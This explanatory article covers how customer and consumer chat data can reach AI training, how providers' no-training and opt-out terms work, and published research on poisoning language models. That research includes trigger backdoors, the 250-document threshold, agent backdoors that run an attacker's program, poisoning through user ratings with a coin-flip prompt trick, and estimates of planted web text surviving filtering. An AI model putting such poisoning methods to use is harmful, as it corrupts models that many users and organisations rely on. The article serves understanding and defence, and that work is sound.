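# Training data poisoning through user data, and what no-training contracts do about it

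## How data sent to an AI provider can end up in training

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. A provider is a company that trains such a model and serves it to others. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many organisations build on these models instead of training their own. A credit union may use one to answer questions in the chat window on its website, and a health plan may use one to summarise calls with patients. These organisations are the provider's customers, and they send it member data, which is information about the people they serve.

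Member data includes names and account numbers, but also an uploaded pay slip, a loan officer's note, or a model's reply that repeats something from either. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a study of six American developers' privacy policies, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that a conversation can reveal far more than a bare fact about someone's health. For example, a record might show that a person has HIV, while in a chat about treatment the same person may explain that the infection came from intravenous drug use. California's privacy law, which the study uses as its standard, classes health information, account logins and certain financial account details as sensitive, so much of what a credit union or health plan handles is sensitive under that law.

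Providers can train later models on the text that people send to current ones, and this can do harm in two ways. First, bad data can corrupt a model and affect everyone who later relies on it. Someone may plant misleading examples on purpose, which is called data poisoning, or the bad data may get in by mistake. Second, a model can store parts of its training text closely enough to repeat them, so something a member told her credit union could turn up in an answer to a stranger. Customers can guard against both harms with a no-training term, a contract clause that bars the provider from training on what they send. How much the clause achieves depends on how a message would get into training.

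### From the chat window to the next model

Suppose a credit union member opens the chatbot and types that she lost her job in March and wants to skip the June payment on her car loan. The credit union's software usually combines her message with instructions about how the chatbot should behave, the earlier part of the conversation and, often, records such as her name, loan balance and payment history. It sends all of this, called the prompt, to the provider through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a model and receive its replies.

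At this point the model has not changed. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and answering a question does not alter them. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, a trade-press report, says that each model in OpenAI's API is a fixed version that has finished training, and that requests do not update it. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, it is usually because the software around it saved some text and added it to the new prompt. Saving that text raises privacy questions, but it does not train the model.

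The member's words can reach a later model only if the provider logs them and keeps the log until someone copies it into a training set. According to its API documentation, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API features by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm.

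The provider then selects which stored conversations may enter a training set. It can sort them by account type, by the user's settings or by whether the user rated the answer. It normally excludes the credit union's message at this step because the message arrived through the API, and OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. The log may well still exist for its 30 days, so a promise not to train on data does not mean that the data isn't stored.

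A conversation selected for training is then filtered. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes how the company detaches consumer chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and then runs tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models also lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it. King and colleagues note that stripping identifiers still leaves what a person discloses through context, and what a model can infer from it. If the member mentions that she worked at the only paper mill in a small town, deleting her name does not make her anonymous. Deleting names also does not correct false statements, so this kind of filtering offers little protection against a corrupted model.

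Finally, the provider has to train a model on that data set and deploy it before the message can affect what other people see. A message becomes training data only if the provider logs it, keeps it long enough, selects it, lets it through the filters and uses the data set. A no-training term is meant to stop this process at selection.

The later in this process data is kept out of training, the more its exclusion depends on the provider's rules staying the same, because a stored conversation is still available if the rules change. Once a model has been trained on a message, deleting the log does not remove the message's influence on the model. King and colleagues raise the possibility that data could still influence a model even after the developer no longer keeps it. Anthropic tells users that their rights to object or request deletion are limited for training data, and that acting on such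 requests is complex.

### Which stages of training can use conversations

Training happens in stages that use different material. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the provider collects a large body of text, mostly from the web, and has the model predict each next piece of it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A provider could also add logged conversations at this stage. King and colleagues see a growing incentive to do so, because developers admit that they have already scraped as much English-language text from the web as they can, and their own users keep producing new text.

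Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. Real conversations suit this well because they contain what people actually ask. Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it that human reviewers for this consumer service judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. A training example built this way could pair a user's question with a reviewer's answer.

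A customer can also fine-tune a model privately, as a credit union might do with its past replies to members. This is separate from the provider's own training. OpenAI promises business customers that only they can use their custom models, and Maginative reports that files uploaded for such a model are not added to OpenAI's general training data.

In preference training, people or automated graders compare or score answers, and the training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies are a natural source of these ratings. When Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on consumer data, its *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gave pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as the first example of what its models could learn from. Several providers collect the whole conversation along with the rating, presumably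 because a rating means little without the exchange it refers to.

Conversations can be used in pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training, while ratings are used mainly in preference training or to select good examples for fine-tuning. Providers seldom disclose which stage a given user's chats went into. They tend to write that they may use content to "train" or "improve" their models, which covers everything from including chats in the pretraining text to using a single rating.

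### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Whether a provider selects a conversation for training depends mostly on the kind of account it came from. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has by default excluded data that customers send through its API. Data sent before then could have gone into training, according to Maginative. IAPP's *OpenAI updates AI model training policies* (2023), a news brief from an association of privacy professionals, reported the change the next day, along with a 30-day retention limit for API users. OpenAI now applies the same default to ChatGPT Business and Enterprise and to its products for healthcare, universities and teachers.

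King and colleagues call the outcome a "two-tiered system", in which most consumers have to opt out, if they can, to get a protection that paying customers have by default. However, the tier depends on the terms that govern the account rather than on payment itself. A person who pays for ChatGPT Pro or Claude Max is still on consumer terms. Neither the sensitivity of the data nor the identity of the person typing changes which terms apply.

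If an employee of the credit union pastes a member's loan file into a personal ChatGPT account, the file falls under consumer terms, regardless of the credit union's own contract. Consumer terms also apply if a member asks her own chatbot about the loan, although in that case she has chosen to disclose the information.

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly agreed to it. That month, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a training setting for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code from those accounts. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and choose a setting; after that, they had to choose one to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training, and otherwise for 30 days, as before. The change applies to new chats and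 to old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic does not use deleted conversations in future training. It exempted all services under its commercial terms: Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education, and the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

Anthropic presents the training setting as a choice, and new users see it when they sign up. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the revised policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. King and colleagues interpret it the same way. On that interpretation, all six developers in their study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) trained on consumer chats by default.

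That count is now out of date. Microsoft released a new version of its consumer Copilot app on 18 August 2026, and Microsoft states that it does not use prompts, responses or file contents from that app to train foundation models, the large general models underneath. People who still have the older app remain under the older rules, by which Microsoft trains on their conversations unless they opt out or belong to an excluded group, such as users under 18. The defaults for the main consumer products in late 2026 look like this:

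| Provider | Consumer product | Does the provider train on chats by default? | What it can still use after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | The entire conversation, if the user gives feedback on it |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Users face a choice; the policy permits training unless they disable it | Conversations the user rates; conversations flagged for safety review |
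| Google | Gemini Apps | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Feedback, plus the last 24 hours of chats |
| Microsoft | Copilot, new app | No, for foundation models | No opt-out needed; feedback may improve Copilot but does not train foundation models |
| Microsoft | Copilot, older app | Yes, with exclusions | Human review of suspected violations continues |

The best evidence on Meta and Amazon is King and colleagues' reading of documents from May 2025. Meta stated that it could train on conversations with its chatbot and offered no clear way to opt out. Amazon did not mention AI training in its privacy policy, but it told users in a notice inside its Nova chatbot that it might keep and review their interactions to improve its AI models.

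### When an opt-out does not apply

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (for its older app) all describe their training opt-outs as covering new or future conversations, so opting out generally does not undo training that has already taken place. An opt-out may also cover less than a user expects. For example, switching off training in ChatGPT does not change the separate control for training on full coding environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

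Feedback is the exception that people are most likely to trigger by accident. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. A version of the article on OpenAI's main website, dated 13 March 2026, has much the same rules for consumers and businesses but lacks this exception. Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after detaching it from the user's ID. It leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat.

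When a Gemini user has Keep Activity off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its AI models. If the user then sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats as context, not just the conversation they rated. It also collects any uploads and connected-app data in those chats, and may use all of it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. It also says that the Gemini settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

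Safety review is different because the user does not start it. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer conversation, the company may use it to improve how it detects usage policy violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team. This stated purpose is narrower than improving Claude in general. But the conversations a safety system might flag, such as those about self-harm or fraud, are also the kind people would least like a company to keep.

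These rules change often. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that product releases and regulatory action drive most of the edits to providers' privacy policies, and that many of the edits concern what the provider itself collects. Microsoft went from announcing training on consumer chats to ruling it out for foundation models in about two years, while Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Business customers are better protected because their data is excluded from training by default. However, OpenAI lets API customers opt in, and one of the ways it lists is giving feedback in the Playground, its web page for trying out models.

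## What data poisoning is and how much bad data it takes

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into the provider's systems. Anyone who publishes a web page may get poisoned examples into the pretraining data, if the provider collects that page. A contractor who writes sample answers can put poisoned ones into the fine-tuning data. If the provider trains on users' conversations, an ordinary user can also poison the data through what they type or how they rate the replies.

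The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make a model worse in general, for instance by mislabelling training examples, from backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model performs as well as before, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker can also try to shift a model's answers to all users, without using a trigger, for example by making it favour one brand of printer.

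### Attacks that leave the model unchanged

People often confuse poisoning with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page, or other text that the model will read while handling a request. The model may follow those instructions, but its parameters stay the same, and requests that don't include the text are unaffected.

Planting text in a document store works in a similar way. A credit union's software might search a store of fee schedules and loan rules and add the relevant passages to its chatbot's prompt. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that planted five false documents per question and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The results depend heavily on the model. In the tests in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), several open-weight models often repeated the planted claims, while GPT-5-mini mostly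 declined to answer.

The credit union can fix a document store that contains a bad document by deleting that document. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters, so deleting the data after training does not undo its effect. Prompt injection and planted documents don't involve training, so a no-training term does not protect against them.

### Measuring poison as a percentage

Researchers used to describe the strength of a pretraining attack by the share of the data the attacker controlled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that controlled 0.1%. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then turned each model into a chatbot with clean fine-tuning and preference training, and checked whether the poison still had an effect.

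They tried four attacks:

- making the model produce gibberish after a trigger;
- making it repeat the contents of its prompt after a trigger;
- making it comply with harmful requests after a trigger;
- making it prefer a particular product or false fact, with no trigger.

Every attack except the one on harmful requests measurably persisted through the later training. For a credit union or health plan, the prompt-repeating attack is probably the most worrying, because the prompt may contain a member's records. The gibberish attack was the easiest to plant and still worked when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

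If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued that this was still achievable, and estimated that someone could poison up to 0.27% of one open pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiments could not show whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

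### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

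The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of these 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic explains that the team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors, such as writing insecure code, only become measurable after fine-tuning. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to the i-th of N tokens, then:

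perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model gave a typical token a 1 in 100 chance. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. A working backdoor would produce a large rise with the trigger and normal text without it.

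With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was not far harder to poison than the smallest, so the percentage of poisoned data did not decide the outcome.

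Anthropic's charts of the same runs suggest that 100 documents failed because training ended before the models had seen enough poisoned data. In the two largest models, the trigger had little effect until the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which perplexity climbed steeply. In the smallest, the climb came somewhere between 150 and 250. It is less clear why a model needs about that many, but Souly and colleagues suspect that it has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, because packing many poisoned examples into the same update made each one less effective.

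The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, was enough to make the model produce gibberish, but with 100,000 tokens the attack no longer clearly worked. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed and Zhang and colleagues measured success after chatbot training. Still, both sets of results put the threshold for gibberish between 100,000 and a million tokens.

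### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the public API to switch to German. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

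For this last experiment they fitted a formula to the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. Other settings mattered more than dataset size. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

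### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Providers train a model further between pretraining and release, so a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive that later training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor that made the model switch to German faded slowly as pretraining continued on clean text. In fine-tuning, the backdoor for harmful requests almost disappeared after 100,000 further clean examples.

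Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, though the provider has to train against the right behaviour. Safety training routinely covers harmful requests, but it may not cover a backdoor that makes a chatbot misstate a credit union's hardship policy.

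Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned data to a finished model that still misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated one for three of the four behaviours they tested, with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The 250-document result comes from tests of a simple, low-stakes behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

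More recent evidence suggests that teaching a model complex behaviour takes far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, with documents that taught the models to download and run an attacker's program after a trigger.

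The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the data poisoned. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could come up in ordinary work, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in about half of all single attempts. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in the agent's input, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

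However, 250 documents had no effect at any model size, and 2,500 produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts. The effect of a fixed number of documents also varied between models. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single runs, so chance may explain a lot of the difference, but they don't show the similar effect across model sizes that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish.

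The amount of poisoned data needed in fine-tuning also varies with the behaviour the attacker wants. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poison that slants a model's answers on chosen tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden harmful action in an agent. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, they found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

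| Planted behaviour | Stage | How much poison it took | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents; 100 failed | Souly and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program | Pretraining | About 500,000 documents (0.1%) for the results above | Hu and colleagues |
| Switching to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | Souly and colleagues |
| Hidden harmful action by an agent | Fine-tuning | Usually about 1,000 examples; fewer than 750 always failed | Pallakonda and colleagues |
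| Slanted answers on chosen tasks | Fine-tuning | 10 examples gave 38.8% success on average | *PoisonForge* |

The number of examples needed to poison a model varies, but most of these studies support the conclusion that adding clean data is a poor defence.

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

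Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, L:

L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(a + qC))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and a and k are constants. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and k = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength L of about 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 closely matching clean examples. As C grows, L approaches 1/(1 + k/P), which depends only on P.

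The effect still needed at least about 500 poisoned examples in one model and a few thousand in another. Clarke and colleagues tested it only in a simple image classifier and in the fine-tuning of two small language models. But the effect means a provider could test a suspicious batch of data alone, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after mixing the batch with similar clean data.

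The percentage of poisoned data may matter more in preference training. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor.

### How much planted text reaches the training set

In all these experiments, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker first has to get it there, and Anthropic argues that this is the main obstacle, more than the exact number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that a provider would use one poisoned page could make that page longer.

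*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted in web comment sections would reach a pretraining set. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that an attacker can add text to a page, that the crawler and text extractor capture it, and that it survives filtering.

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they did not post anything. Instead they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through the tools behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for general page quality, English and well-written content. The overall probability was therefore:

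0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues also used the method to rule out an attack through automated web advertising, after finding that crawlers almost never collect the adverts' text.

If a fraction p of submitted items reaches the training set, an attacker who needs n items there must submit about n/p. With n = 250 and p = 0.13%, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

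But the estimate combines two different kinds of text. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents behind the figure of 250 averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain much less poison than 250 documents. The comments were also readable questions and answers, not gibberish. Readability matters because some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, only 1.2% of the gibberish poison survived, compared with 65.3% of claims that one company or product was better than another. With rewriting, the gibberish attack would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. On the other hand, the 3.4% counts every page without comments as a failure, and an attacker could skip those pages.

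Poisoned data that reaches the training set may also have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned versions shrank to under three percentage points. Larger models kept less of the bias, although in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more of the backdoor. This may be because clean fine-tuning rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to correct the behaviour, while any change in how the model answers can weaken a general bias.

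### Applying the calculation to conversations

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many conversations an attacker would have to submit through a chatbot. If the provider's selection and filtering let through 1% of submitted conversations, the attacker would have to submit about 250/0.01 = 25,000 to get 250 into the training set.

This is an average. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance, 25,000 submissions would fall short of 250 about half the time, and the attacker would need nearly 28,000 to be 95% sure. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because thousands of similar messages may all fail together if the provider removes duplicates or blocks the accounts that sent them. The calculation also assumes that filtering leaves the poison intact.

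The bigger uncertainty is whether 250 is the right number for conversations. It comes from long documents in pretraining, but a provider may use conversations in fine-tuning instead. The fine-tuning thresholds in the table run from ten examples to about a thousand. Developers also often fine-tune a model to reproduce only the assistant's side of a conversation, which a user can influence but doesn't write. And p is unknown, because providers don't publish what fraction of eligible conversations they train on. That fraction could be much lower than 1% for a provider with hundreds of millions of users, or higher for unusual conversations that the provider wants.

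If the provider keeps to a no-training term, it doesn't train on that customer's data, so p is zero and no number of submissions through that customer's chatbot would be enough to poison the model. The term has no effect on poison that reaches the model from the web or from consumer accounts.

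## Poisoning a model through conversations and ratings

When a provider trains on consumer chats, a rating is probably more useful to an attacker than a typed message. The provider may train only on the assistant's replies, and a thumbs-up marks a reply as one to produce more often. The attacker can also influence what the reply says, because a chatbot will usually repeat a sentence if asked.

### How a rating changes the model

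In the classic form of preference training, the provider collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which one a person preferred. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score R that fits those choices. For two answers A and B, the usual formula is:

probability that a person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

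Suppose the reward model scores an accurate answer one point above a false one. The formula then predicts that people will prefer the accurate answer 73% of the time. Each new vote shifts the scores in proportion to the predicted probability of the opposite vote, so a vote for the accurate answer has a weight of 0.27 and a vote for the false one has a weight of 0.73. At those scores, one dishonest vote outweighs two honest ones. But a small minority still can't get the false answer scored higher on a popular question. If 95% of the votes favour the accurate answer, training on them moves the predicted preference towards 95%. An attacker does better on a question that hardly anyone else rates, such as one about a small credit union's hardship policy.

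A thumbs-up concerns a single answer, with nothing to compare it to. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a training method that can use such ratings directly, without a reward model. It measures how far training has moved the probability of an answer:

r = ln(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

It then tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

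Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, β sets how strongly ratings count, z measures the model's overall drift, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Upvoted answers therefore become more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, also works without a reward model but needs pairs of answers.

### An attack with only prompts and ratings

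In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with only a chat window and rating buttons could change what a model tells everyone else. The figures here come from the paper's later version, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026.

One target was a made-up animal called a wag. A model trained on nothing about wags is unlikely to describe one, so the attacker would have nothing to upvote. If the attacker instructs the model to assert that wags exist, nearly every response will do so, and training can barely raise the rate. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that produces the false answer about half the time.

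Hillel and colleagues did this by asking the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should say the wag is an African jungle animal that likes apples. On tails, it should say the wag is not a recognised species. The attacker upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. In a stronger version, the attacker adds "What is a Wag?" to the end of the prompt, so that training links the false answer to that question.

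The trick worked on all three models the researchers tried. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and two small open-weight models gave it more often, Qwen 2.5-7B at 47% and Zephyr-7B at 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check the prompting and did not retrain it.

To simulate a provider's update, they trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They then asked the retrained model about the planted material without mentioning a coin, as another user would. Besides fictional creatures, they tried planting false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and insecure Python code. The code switched off the check that a website is genuine, which can let an eavesdropper read or alter data sent to the site.

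| What the attacker planted | When the model chose between two answers | When the model answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | Chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack, 51% after it, and 65% with the question added | No lasting effect, even with 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | No lasting effect, even with 2,000 poisoned examples |
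| Insecure code | 53% after | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

For the false news, Hillel and colleagues also varied the number of ratings. A hundred poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples. As with the 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel the poison because most of those ratings are about other subjects.

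The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are mostly what other users ask. The false facts and headlines appeared only with very large amounts of poisoned data. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. Insecure code spread much more easily. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model already knew the insecure pattern, so the ratings only had to make it more common, while a new fact had to override what the model had learned in pretraining. On this evidence, a few hundred ratings are more likely to reinforce a harmful pattern the model already knows than to teach it a new false fact.

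The attack's effect also depended on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the fictional-animal attack with DPO, they reported an effect of 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below the 51% and 65% in the table. DPO also had a limited effect in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026). After training with 10% poisoned pairs, two models preferred the planted answer on nearly all the pairs they had trained on, but this carried over only partly to new prompts, possibly because DPO widens the gap between two answers without directly making the preferred one likely.

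*LLM Hypnosis* shows that an ordinary user's access can be enough to poison a model, at least a small one whose developer trains on unfiltered ratings. It doesn't show that the attack would work on ChatGPT or Gemini. One person is unlikely to supply 10%, or even 1%, of a large provider's ratings, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that commercial providers use. A provider might also notice hundreds of prompts about coin flips, although the attack worked as well, or slightly better, when the prompts used several wordings instead of one.

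### Earlier attacks and the access they assumed

Most earlier studies gave the attacker control over replies or labels, so they say less about what an ordinary user could do.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions. They noted that OpenAI had trained its InstructGPT models partly on prompts people submitted through its website. They assumed an attacker could add a few dozen to a few hundred examples, each with a correct or incorrect output, but could not see inside the model. With 100 poisoned examples among roughly 5,000 training examples, they taught a model to treat negative text as positive whenever it mentioned James Bond. The model misjudged 92.8% of such texts in tasks it had not trained on.

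They also tried an attack in which every label was correct. They picked mildly positive texts that mentioned James Bond many times, so that the model would link the name with praise. With 100 of these texts, the model misjudged 55.6% of the test texts. This version is harder to defend against, because the poison works even if the provider's own staff check or rewrite every label.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) also assume that the attacker can edit the data. For their benchmark, *PoisonBench*, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of preference pairs to mention a brand or a political subject, and added the question "What do you think?" to the prompts as a trigger. Among the 22 models they tested, the trigger raised the average rate of such mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were more vulnerable in some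 model families and less so in others.

Fu and colleagues found that the planted mentions grew exponentially with the share of poisoned pairs. For the model Llama-3-8B and the brand Tesla, the fitted line was:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentioned Tesla and r is the share of poisoned data. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the mentions by about four. At 3%, the formula gives a rate of only about 4.5%, so a steep curve can still produce a small effect. They varied the share within one dataset, so these results can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of examples.

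In RankPoison, the attack described in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can change only the labels. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who can search the entire dataset and choose which preferences to reverse. Reversing 5% of them made a model write longer answers than an unpoisoned one on 73.1% of prompts. Longer answers can cost customers more because providers commonly charge by the token. When Wang and colleagues chose at random among the suitable pairs, the figure was 57.1%. An ordinary user can't search other people's ratings, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what a user could do.

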